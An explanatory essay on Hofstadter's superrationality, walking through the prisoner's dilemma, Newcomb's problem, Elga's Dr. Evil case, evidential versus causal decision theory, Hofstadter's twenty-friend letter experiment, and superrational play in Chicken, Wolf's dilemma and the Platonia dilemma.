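# Hofstadter's Superrationality and the Dr. Evil and Newcomb Cases

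## What happens in the prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the Dr. Evil case?

Superrationality means making a choice by taking into account that everyone in the group reasons the same way and so will reach the same answer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the idea in his *Scientific American* column in 1983 as an answer to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who each do the best they can for themselves both end up worse off than they needed to be. Many decision theorists think his answer is wrong, and the same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has predicted a person's choice before the person makes it. A later thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga raises a related difficulty. A villain called Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him, and he has to decide what to do.

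### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation came up with the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists to follow. In the version Hofstadter (1983) gives in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, two accomplices sit in separate cells, unable to communicate, and a prosecutor offers them both the same deal. If both claim innocence, each serves two years. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. If both confess, each serves four.

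Jail terms are awkward to reason with because less is better, so Hofstadter turns them into points by subtracting each sentence from five. He also uses the standard names for the moves. Staying silent is "cooperating" (with the accomplice, that is, and not with the prosecutor) and confessing is "defecting". The row player's points come first in each cell:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
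|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four payoffs has a letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 that a lone defector gets. R, the reward, is the 3 that each player gets for mutual cooperation. P, the punishment, is the 1 that each gets for mutual defection, and S, the sucker's payoff, is the 0 that a lone cooperator gets. The game is a dilemma because T > R > P > S, and the exact numbers matter less than this order. Hofstadter also requires R to be larger than the average of T and S. This only matters when the same two people play many rounds, where it ensures that they cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

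Superrationality concerns the prisoner's dilemma played once, so neither player can return a favour or take revenge in a later round. In Hofstadter (1985), *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his columns, two anonymous strangers each send a telegram containing the word "cooperate" or "defect", and receive $5, $3, $1 or nothing according to the same table. Hofstadter stipulates that each player wants as much money as possible for himself, doesn't care whether he beats the other, and feels no goodwill towards him. A player who did feel goodwill would value the outcomes differently, and the numbers in the table would no longer describe his situation.

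If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. If the other player defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. In game theory, one option dominates another if it pays more whatever the other party does or has done, so defection dominates cooperation. The game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options and that swapping the players swaps their payoffs, so the other player can reason the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a player only has to know his own payoffs to make the argument for defecting, and need not assume that the other player is rational.

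Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only his own move. John Nash defined the concept in 1950, and *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as game theory's default solution concept. The table shows why no other outcome qualifies. From mutual cooperation, either player can go from 3 to 5 by switching to defection. Where one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by switching. From mutual defection, anyone who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Yet mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that both players would gladly exchange for another. Hofstadter objects that people who reason alike will never reach the two outcomes where one cooperates and the other defects, so they are choosing only between a payoff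 of 3 each and a payoff of 1 each.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented his puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969. Nozick later restated the rules in Martin Gardner's mathematical column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

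The contents of the opaque box depend on a predictor, whom Nozick calls the Being. He has already correctly predicted the choices of many people in this same situation. Nozick suggests thinking of him as a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology and measures people's brains before he predicts. If the Being predicts one-boxing, he puts the million in the opaque box. If he predicts two-boxing, he leaves it empty. He also leaves it empty if he predicts that the person will leave the decision to some random event, so there is nothing to gain from tossing a coin. The chooser knows these rules, and chooses after the Being has made his prediction and either filled the box or left it empty.

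| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates because it pays exactly $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, and the contents are fixed before the choice. But people who reason this way nearly always find the opaque box empty, while those who leave the $1,000 behind nearly always get $1 million. That record is the core of the case for one-boxing. Of the first 148 of Gardner's readers who wrote in, 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent.

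Unlike the players in the prisoner's dilemma, the Being in Newcomb's problem receives no payoff. This makes it a decision problem for one person, in which the notion of a Nash equilibrium is not useful, though dominance still applies.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) cannot get at him, so it sends him a message. The PDF tells him that it has just created a duplicate of him, "Dup", and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation inside its skepticism lab. It also tells him that Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment, and that both of them are now reading this message.

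The PDF, which controls Dup's surroundings, then threatens to torture Dup unless, within ten minutes, he does what corresponds to deactivating the battlestation and surrendering. If he does, the PDF will treat him well. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages, so he can't dismiss any of this as a bluff.

The PDF threatens only Dup. It has no more power over the real Dr. Evil than it had before, and Dr. Evil does not care what happens to his duplicates. A reader who was sure he was Dr. Evil could ignore the message and launch. But Dr. Evil and Dup have the same memories and the same view of a control panel, so neither can tell which one he is. The apology for leaving out the name is part of the trap, since a letter addressed to Dr. Evil by name would have misled one of its two readers.

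Elga gives no numbers, only an order of preference: the evil plans are not worth the risk of torture. Seen by whoever is reading the message, the possibilities are these:

| | Reader is Dr. Evil | Reader is Dup |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrender** | The plan fails, and the reader gives up a safe position | Good treatment |
| **Do not surrender** | The attack goes ahead | Torture |

Neither option dominates, because holding out is better in the left column and surrendering is better in the right. The answer therefore depends on how likely the reader should think each column is. His belief about which column applies is self-locating, which means that it concerns who, where or when he is rather than what the world is like. He may know every relevant fact about the moon and the lab and still wonder which of the two men he is. Elga argues that he should consider the two possibilities equally likely,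 and therefore surrender.

That argument relies only on the thought "I may be the copy". The message could also lead Dr. Evil to think "the copy will decide as I do". If Dup's experiences keep matching Dr. Evil's for the full ten minutes, then whenever one of them has the experience of surrendering, the other does too. Elga does not rely on this second thought, and a person could accept either thought without the other. For example, someone might be certain that he is the original and still expect his duplicate to choose as he does.

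### Expected utility and two ways of computing it

Dominance gave no answer in the Dr. Evil case, and even where it does give one, it can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The argument is that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. This has the same form as the case for defecting, and it is obviously a bad argument, because studying makes him more likely to pass.

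The solution is to compute expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives figures for the exam example. Passing is worth 1 to a student who has studied and 5 to one who has had fun instead, while failing is worth −8 and −2 respectively. If the chance of passing is 90 per cent with studying and 20 per cent without, then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

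So dominance reasoning is safe only when the states of the world (passing or failing, a full box or an empty one) are independent of the act. An act can be evidence that a state obtains without causing it, and decision theorists disagree about whether the state then counts as independent of the act.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act shows about the world. Its formula weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act:

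EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the possible states, U is utility, and P(S | A) is the probability of S assuming one does A.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. For states that the act cannot cause, the weight is simply the probability of the state:

EU(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A and S)

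Studying can cause a student to pass an exam, so a causal decision theorist has to describe the student's states differently before using this formula. David Lewis defined each state as a complete hypothesis about how the things one cares about depend on what one does, such as "I will pass if I study and fail if I don't". With these states, CDT also favours studying, and the two theories agree in most of ordinary life.

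In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing. Suppose the chooser is 95 per cent confident that the prediction is right, whichever way he chooses, and cares about money in proportion to its amount. With the EDT formula, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. CDT replaces the 95 per cent with q, the chooser's probability that the million is already in the box. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q.

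EDT and CDT can disagree in the same way in the prisoner's dilemma. If a player is 80 per cent confident that the other will choose as he does, the EDT formula gives cooperating a value of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting a value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The CDT formula gives 3q for cooperating and 1 + 4q for defecting, where q is now the probability that the other player cooperates, so defecting has the higher value whatever q is.

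### What the cases share

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) restates the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's payoffs. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each gets a million if and only if the *other* leaves his thousand. A prisoner therefore gets $1,001,000 (T) if only he takes the thousand, $1,000,000 (R) if neither does, $1,000 (P) if both do, and $0 (S) if only the other does. Each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner's choice replaces the prediction.

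Lewis also argued that the prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. It doesn't even have to be thought of as a prediction, because the puzzle only needs some process whose result is a guide to what the chooser will do. The best such process he could think of was to make a replica of the person, put it in a replica of his predicament and watch what it does, which closely resembles what happens in the PDF's skepticism lab.

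In each story, the other party's choice or prediction matches the chooser's own, though neither causes the other. They match because they have a common source. Similarly, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, because both results reflect the coin's bias, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. In the prisoner's dilemma, the common source is a way of thinking that the two players share. In Newcomb's problem, it is the state of the chooser's brain when the Being examined it. In Elga's story, it is the duplication itself. Dr. Evil can't cause Dup's hand to move in the lab by anything he does on the moon, but if the copy is good enough, Dup's hand will move when his does.

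## What did Hofstadter mean by superrationality?

In a postscript to his May 1983 column, Hofstadter admits that he could not accept the argument for defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma (one played only once), even though it looked flawless to him. For the June column, he tried the game on people he knew. *Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints that column, in which he argues for cooperating and uses the word "superrational". In a later postscript, he wonders whether his argument works.

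### The letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter sent the same letter to twenty friends, and *Scientific American* agreed to provide the money. Each friend had to pick C for cooperate or D for defect, and that choice would count against each of the other nineteen. Each pairing paid a player $5, $3, $1 or nothing, as in the usual prisoner's dilemma. If everyone picked C, each would get 19 × $3 = $57, and if everyone picked D, each would get $19. A lone defector would make $95 and leave the others with $54 each.

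The friends had to telephone their answers, with a short explanation, on the day the letter arrived, and could not consult anyone. Hofstadter asked them to play purely for their own gain and told them not to count on sharing the winnings later. He also said that they were all about equally bright.

Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator got 5 × $3 = $15.

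Most of the defectors whose reasons he quotes gave some version of the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to a pair of buttons, one of which always pays more than the other. Sidney Nagel had lost sleep over the letter and wanted to cooperate, but he reasoned that nothing he did would affect anyone else, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments had shown that cooperation does well when the same players meet repeatedly, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner defected with regret and said the problem was like Newcomb's.

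Hofstadter did not find the cooperators' reasoning much more satisfying. Chris Morgan decided by tossing a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled than swindle someone, and Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Hofstadter thought that Dennett and Brenner had given the right answer for the wrong reasons.

Scott Buresh came closer to the reasoning Hofstadter was hoping for. He assumed that everyone else's mind worked like his own, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate, which was a very good estimate. But he then worked out that with that many cooperators he would make about three times as much by defecting, so he defected.

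Hofstadter points out that this kind of calculation always favours defecting. If k of the other nineteen players cooperate, a cooperator gets 3k dollars. A defector gets 5k dollars from the cooperators and 19 − k dollars from the rest, for a total of 19 + 4k, which is 19 + k more. In Hofstadter's view, Buresh went wrong by using his own mind to estimate k and then deciding as if k had nothing to do with his decision.

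### The argument

Hofstadter's own solution has five steps:

1. All the players are in the same situation, want as much money as possible for themselves, and decide by reasoning alone. They all know this about each other.
2. A valid argument is valid for everyone. If reasoning settles what one player should do, it settles it in the same way for all of them.
3. So all the players will give the same answer, and the only possible results are that everyone cooperates or that everyone defects.
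4. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.
5. Each player prefers $57, so each should cooperate.

The letter did not fully establish the first step. Hofstadter later wished he had included a paragraph telling the players that they were all very rational, that they should ignore morality and guilt, and that everyone was reading the same instructions. His friends knew only that he considered them equally bright. Their fourteen-to-six split is therefore weak evidence against the argument, which concerns players who know much more about each other than his friends did.

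The second step assumes that reasoning settles which choice to make. Robert Wolf, a mathematician who specialises in logic, denied this. He called the dilemma a paradox with no rational solution and said that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter replied that someone who thinks logic gives no answer isn't entitled to say "therefore". That is a fair objection to Wolf's decision, but it doesn't show that logic gives an answer. If it gives none, the players will fall back on temperament and habit, and they may not make the same choice.

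Game theorists can accept that rational players in a symmetric game will all make the same choice. At least in the prisoner's dilemma, they already expect everyone to defect. They disagree with Hofstadter about when a player may use the assumption that choices will match. In the standard analysis, she looks for her best move while holding the other players' choices fixed, and only then notices that everyone has chosen the same move. Hofstadter has her assume from the start that the choices will match, which leaves her with two outcomes to compare. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, describes this as reasoning only on the diagonal of the payoff table, where the players' moves are the same.

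This argument predates Hofstadter. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces it to a 1966 book by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who did not press it strongly and later supported a different solution. Lawrence Davis discussed it in a philosophy journal in 1977. Hofstadter named and defined it, and he tried harder than Rapoport to make it convincing.

### Arithmetic, envelopes and concerts

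One way to put the conclusion is "If I choose C, then everyone will choose C". Hofstadter concedes that this sounds like a belief in voodoo, an objection that decision theorists have raised seriously. He answers it with an example from arithmetic. A schoolgirl in Belknap County, New Hampshire, and a schoolboy in Modoc County, California, both divide 507 by 13 and get 39, without communicating. Before working it out, the girl might guess that the answer is 49. But she can already be sure that if she gets 49, the boy will too, and likewise for 39.

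Hofstadter wants his readers to understand the sentence about choosing C in the same way. He says "choose" is the wrong word, because nobody chooses the answer to a division problem. It would be better to say that if reasoning leads one player to C, it will lead the others there as well.

Hofstadter uses the sealed envelopes to respond to people like Nagel, who think of the other answers as fixed. He supposes that they are fixed and already on the table in front of the last player, and asks the reader to imagine that the envelopes contain other people's answers to the division problem. The reader is about to seal up the answer 49, but checks it and corrects it to 39. This doesn't change the numbers in the other envelopes, only what the reader thinks was in them all along. Similarly, a player whose reasoning takes him from D to C should change his mind about what the others have already written.

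The sum shows that two minds can agree without any contact, but not that a player may choose between two ways of agreeing by asking which one pays better. The schoolgirl doesn't use the boy's answer to work out her own, and she would still get 39 if nobody else were doing the sum. She also couldn't argue that, since they are bound to agree, they should agree on 49 because the teacher gives a prize for large numbers. The superrational player does argue in roughly this way. She compares $57 with $19 only because she expects to match the others, so that expectation is a premise of her reasoning as well as a consequence of it.

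Hofstadter is aware of something like this problem. He tells the reader to take his pick between all C's and all D's, then adds that "Take your pick" is completely misleading, because a player who follows logic isn't free to pick. His answer is that the solution reinforces itself. The more convinced a player is by the case for cooperating, the more certain he should be that the others are convinced too. But he says this holds for defecting as well, so the reinforcement alone can't show which answer is right.

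In his third illustration, you and your friend Jane have the same taste in music, and two concerts take place on the same evening. You can't bear to miss Concert A, but you are curious about a violinist playing in Concert B, so you hope Jane will go to B and tell you about it. Her report would be valuable because she hears music just as you do, but for the same reason she will go to A. If she does go to B, her taste differs from yours, and you should trust her report less.

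A defector who hopes that the others will cooperate is in the same position, because the more they think like him, the more likely they are to defect too. This is a good reply to anyone who defects hoping that the others won't, but Policansky had no such hope. He opened his phone call by asking for his $19, the amount he would get if everybody defected. Someone who expects everybody else to defect still does better by defecting than by cooperating alone.

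### The definition

Hofstadter notices after telling the concert story that rational players are not quite enough for the argument. Each player must also rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on without end. He calls a group of such reasoners superrational. Superrational thinkers are, "by recursive definition", thinkers who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers.

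He also calls this "renormalized" reasoning, a term from particle physics. A photon's quantum-mechanical structure includes "virtual" electrons, an electron's includes virtual photons, and all of these interact in turn. The renormalized electron already includes the effects of all these interactions. Similarly, Hofstadter says, superrational players don't have to work through an endless series of thoughts about each other's thoughts. They only need to see that their situation is symmetric, and that the same choice is therefore rational for all of them.

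Howard gives a good reason to think that this circular definition isn't empty. He imagines a tournament between computer programs that can read each other's code before they move. His program MIRROR cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Howard shows that such a program is possible by writing one in BASIC that recognises its own text. With payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, he enters five copies of MIRROR and five copies of a program that always defects. Each MIRROR gets 13 points and each defector gets 9. So players can cooperate with all players of their own kind and no others. Hofstadter's friends, though, could not check what kind of opponent they had, as MIRROR can.

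The definition also doesn't give a player a reason to cooperate, which the argument needs. This is clear from the version in *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018), which puts the definition into the language of game theory. There, a player has a superrational type if she is certain that all the others have the same type as she does and that they will all play the move that is best for everyone if everyone plays it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means she is certain that the others will cooperate. But if they do, she gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

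Tohmé and Viglizzo have to add a rule to get the result Hofstadter wanted: a superrational player makes the same move she expects from the others. They describe this as a restriction on the options she considers. Confidence in the other players, however many layers deep, can't replace the rule. The dispute over superrationality is largely about whether a rational person would accept such a restriction.

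They also have to assume that only one move is best for everyone. If two moves tie, superrational players may pick different ones. Fourny says in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) that he is unsure what Hofstadter would make of ties, since the argument depends on there being a single rational answer.

### Altruism, reputation, repeated play and Kant

Superrational players cooperate to get $57 for themselves, not out of altruism, and the letter told them not to try to maximise the total payout. The biologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote about herders ruining a shared pasture by each adding animals to it, thought that what is rational for an individual always conflicts with what is rational for the group. Hofstadter thinks that the conflict disappears once the individuals know that they are all in the same position. He notes that even the defectors in his game got only $43, when they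 would have got $57 if everyone had cooperated. A defender of dominance will reply that a defector who had changed only his own answer would have got $18 instead of $43.

Reputation is not supposed to matter either. The superrational argument would be the same if nobody ever learned who had played what. The experiment didn't entirely exclude reputation, though, because it mattered to Brenner, who knew that the column might print his name.

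The argument also doesn't depend on future rounds. In the tournaments that Hofstadter described in his May column, the winning program was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperation works in such a tournament because it affects what the other player does next. Hofstadter says in the same column that the best policy against an opponent who doesn't respond to one's moves is to defect every time. A player whose choice is already sealed in an envelope can't respond either, yet a month later Hofstadter advised cooperating with such a player. He therefore needed a different reason, which was that the person who filled the envelope had reasoned in the same way as the person now looking at it.

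The argument gives no reason to cooperate with someone who does not reason that way, whether that person will defect regardless or cooperate out of kindness. That leaves only the dominance argument, which favors defecting. In Hofstadter's game, if the only superrational player knew that five of the others would cooperate and fourteen would defect, that player would get $15 by cooperating and $39 by defecting.

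Groups with both superrational and other players are more complicated, because Hofstadter's letter allowed each player only one choice against all nineteen opponents. He doesn't work out this case, but his payoffs are enough to do so. Suppose m of the twenty players are superrational and the rest are certain to defect. If the superrational players all cooperate, each gets 3(m − 1) dollars. If they all defect, each gets $19. So they should cooperate only if there are at least eight of them.

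Superrationality differs most clearly from the ethics of Immanuel Kant, which Gardner mentioned in explaining his choice, because it depends on a prediction about what others will do. Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could will to become universal laws. Hofstadter comes close to this in his September column, where he defines a defection as an act that tempts each person but would make things worse for everyone if everyone did it. But Kant's test applies whether or not others will actually follow the principle, while a superrational player stops cooperating if she has reason to think that the others won't cooperate.

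The economist John Roemer has turned Kant's idea into a formal rule, in which a player asks what would happen if everyone scaled their actions up or down by the same factor. According to *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026), players who follow the rule may get less than ordinary self-interested players in the same group. Superrational players avoid this only if they can tell who else is superrational.

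### Two reasons to expect a match

Hofstadter gives two reasons for expecting other people to choose alike, and he doesn't clearly separate them. The logical reason is that a valid argument compels everyone who follows it to reach the same conclusion, just as the rules of division do. The statistical reason is that people are much alike, so what one person does is a fair guide to what others will do. He conflates them when he argues that because he is typical, cooperating must be the choice of all rational thinkers.

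Hofstadter first gives the statistical reason in his account of the phone calls. The first seven answers he describes were five D's and two C's, and he asks whether it would be reasonable to extrapolate to about fourteen D's and six C's, as television networks do with early election returns. All twenty people felt much the same mixture of pressures, with somewhat different weights, and he expects such a mixture to push a certain percentage of people each way, even though the seven callers had no influence on the other thirteen. The final count was exactly fourteen to six. In September he applied the idea to whole populations, writing that "to sample yourself is to sample the field". For example, a couple may think of the number of children they have as a private matter, while millions of other couples are making the same decision for the same reasons.

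People do seem to use themselves as a sample when predicting what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which the social scientists John Orbell and Robyn Dawes let players decline to play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The statistical evidence suggested that those who played because they expected cooperation based that expectation on their own tendency to cooperate, not on any insight into the other player's character.

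However, the statistical reason supports a much weaker conclusion than the logical one. If logic allows only one answer, then either everyone cooperates or nobody does. But a player who is merely typical of a group should expect the group to split in some proportion, as Buresh expected, and can't conclude that everyone will choose as he does. Two of the twenty friends picked at random would have given the same answer about 56 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected if they had each tossed a coin.

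Each reason can also hold where the other fails. Two children who learned the same wrong method of long division may both write 49, so each child's answer is good evidence of the other's even though no valid argument led to it. An excellent reasoner in a careless crowd may know what reason requires but have little idea what the crowd will do. The letter experiment favours the statistical reason, since extrapolating from the early calls worked. It is evidence against applying the logical reason to real people, because if reason compels one answer, at least six of twenty very bright people missed it. Dr. Evil and his duplicate need neither reason, since they would match even if both reasoned badly and nobody else were like them.

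### Hofstadter's doubts

In the postscript Hofstadter is much less confident. It disturbed him that clear-headed friends could follow his argument, admit that it had some kind of validity, and still reject it. The logician Raymond Smullyan even insisted that he would defect against his own clone. Hofstadter began to wonder whether his faith in superrationality was like being certain that the sentence "This sentence is true" is true. Assuming that the sentence is true never leads to a contradiction, but neither does assuming that it is false. Similarly, a group whose members all believe that rational players cooperate will find that belief confirmed, and so will a group whose members all believe that rational players defect.

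He calls this a Henkin sentence, after the logician Leon Henkin. Henkin's own sentence was about provability rather than truth ("This sentence is provable"), and Löb's theorem shows that it is provable. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, the same theorem can be used to design two programs that read each other's code and provably cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without checking that they are copies of one another.

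Hofstadter then suggests that the one-shot dilemma may be undecidable, meaning that the logic humans have developed so far proves neither answer. People could then add an answer as a new axiom, much as they can add the parallel postulate to the rest of geometry. This concedes more than he seems to realise, because his original argument relied on reasoning to settle the answer for every player. If the dilemma is undecidable, reasoning can't settle it, and players will agree only if they happen to have adopted the same axiom.

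Hofstadter imagines two kinds of society. Members of Type I societies believe it is rational to cooperate, without any coercion, in a one-shot dilemma with other members of Type I societies. Members of Type II societies reject this, whoever they face. Each kind finds its own answer obvious. The definition of Type I is circular, like that of superrationality, but Hofstadter insists it isn't vacuous. He guesses that Type I societies survive in the long run and Type II societies perish, and he wonders whether his experiment would have gone differently in Japan.

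Even if that guess is right, it doesn't settle the argument with his friends. They could all accept that a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors, because Hofstadter's letter gave the figures of $57 and $19. They thought that an individual in either group does better by defecting, and the survival of cooperative societies is compatible with that. Hofstadter expects philosophers to hate the suggestion that natural selection defines good logic. He doesn't quite endorse it, but he says that truth and survival value are "all tangled together", and he proposes to wait "a few spins of the galaxy" to see who is right.

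## How is the superrational choice worked out in a given game?

A superrational player of a symmetric game assumes that everyone will use the same strategy, works out the payoff she would get from each strategy if everyone used it, and picks the one with the highest payoff. In a two-player table, she only has to look at the diagonal, where both players make the same move. Fourny calls the best outcome on the diagonal the Hofstadter equilibrium. Tohmé and Viglizzo prove that when all players of a symmetric game make the same move, they all get the same payoff, so she would get the same answer by maximising anyone else's. So a symmetric game with finitely many moves always has at least one move that is best on the diagonal.

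### Three games with simple answers

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Fourny gives the game these payoffs:

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In Chicken, if both drivers make the same choice, each gets 0 for going straight or 2 for swerving, so superrational drivers both swerve. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since either driver could get 3 instead of 2 by going straight while the other swerves. The two Nash equilibria have one driver swerving and the other going straight, but nothing in the game determines which driver does which.

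The superrational choice may be bad for people outside the game. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* includes a game in which two firms each set a price of 2, 4 or 6. The cheaper firm gets all the sales, and firms with equal prices share them. If both firms charge 2, 4 or 6, each earns 1, 2 or 3 respectively, so superrational firms both charge 6, although either could earn 4 by cutting its own price to 4. Without communicating, they reach the same price as a cartel would, and their customers pay more.

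Robert Wolf, the logician who insisted on defecting, invented a game that Hofstadter calls Wolf's Dilemma. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. The superrational choice is to hold back, and here it is also a Nash equilibrium. Wolf said he would push anyway, even if the others were all logicians. Hofstadter was amazed, but he admitted that a slight doubt about the others can grow once a player realises that they probably share it. If each of the other nineteen has even a one-in-eight chance of pushing, holding back is worth about $79 on average, less than the $100 for pushing.

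### Choosing at random

A player can also leave her choice to a die, as Chris Morgan left his to a coin. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability p, each using her own die. They both cooperate with probability p² and both defect with probability (1 − p)². A given player is the lone cooperator with probability p(1 − p), and the lone defector with the same probability. Each player's expected payoff is therefore

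E(p) = Rp² + (S + T)p(1 − p) + P(1 − p)²

With Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which simplifies to 1 + 3p − p². This rises steadily from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1, so superrational players cooperate for certain, without needing to randomize. Hofstadter says the computation gets more complex with more players but the answer stays the same. For his letter to twenty friends it is hardly more complex, because each player's total is the sum of nineteen pairings, each worth 1 + 3p − p² on average.

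In some prisoner's dilemmas, though, a die does help. The slope of E(p) at p = 1 is 2R − (S + T). If this is negative, a player who cooperates for certain could do better by adding a small chance of defection, assuming that the other player does the same. So certain cooperation is best only if 2R ≥ S + T. The reason is that two players who both cooperate get 2R between them, while two who make different moves get S + T. If S + T is larger, they would like to make different moves, but they have no way of agreeing on who defects. The best they can do is to randomise, and setting the slope of E(p) to zero gives

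p = (S + T − 2P) / (2(S + T − R − P))

If T is 10 instead of 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, then p = (10 − 2) / (2 × (10 − 4)) = 2/3. Both players cooperate four times in nine, they make different moves four times in nine, and both defect one time in nine. Each gets 11/3 on average, or about 3.67, compared with 3 if both always cooperate. As T grows further, p falls towards 1/2, the probability at which players who randomize independently make different moves most often. Because R is larger than P, p never reaches 1/2, so superrational players cooperate more often than not however large T is.

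Hofstadter's requirement that R be larger than the average of T and S therefore matters in a single round too, once players can randomise. His letter ended by asking his friends what they would do if the payoffs made defecting look considerably more attractive, and his column left readers to work out whether a die would help then. It helps if S + T is larger than 2R. If only T changes, certain cooperation remains best until T passes 6. If only P changes, rising from 1 to 2, a lone cooperator loses more and mutual cooperation gains less relative to mutual defection, but the superrational choice is still to cooperate for certain.

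This all assumes that the two dice can land differently. If they always land the same way, the players are back on the diagonal, where the expected payoff, Rp + P(1 − p), is highest at p = 1 whatever T is. Two copies of a deterministic program are in this position if their "random" numbers come from the same formula with the same starting value. To get the 3.67, they would need separate sources of chance. A die wouldn't help Dr. Evil either, because Dup's experiences match his at every moment, so if Dr. Evil sees a four, Dup sees a four.

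Randomising may still leave superrational players worse off than they would be in a Nash equilibrium. Tohmé and Viglizzo give a game in which two players get 1 each if they make different moves and nothing if they make the same one. The superrational choice is to toss a coin, which gives each player 1/2 on average, while both Nash equilibria without randomising give each player 1. To reach one of these equilibria, the players would need some way to distinguish themselves, such as a convention that the older player moves first.

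### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter invented a game in which superrational players need a die. An oil trillionaire called S. N. Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who don't know who the others are. Each may send her a signed telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The winner may not share the money.

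Sending a telegram can't leave a player worse off than not sending one, and it makes her a billionaire if nobody else does. But if all twenty players reason this way, they all get nothing, and they also get nothing if nobody sends one. If each of N players sends a telegram with probability p, a given player wins with probability p(1 − p)^(N−1). This is greatest when 1 − p = (N − 1)p, which gives p = 1/N.

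So each of the twenty players should roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on, say, 1. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then 0.95^19, or about 38 per cent. Each player has a 1.9 per cent chance of winning, which gives expected winnings of almost $19 million. With more players, the chance that somebody wins falls slightly, towards 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

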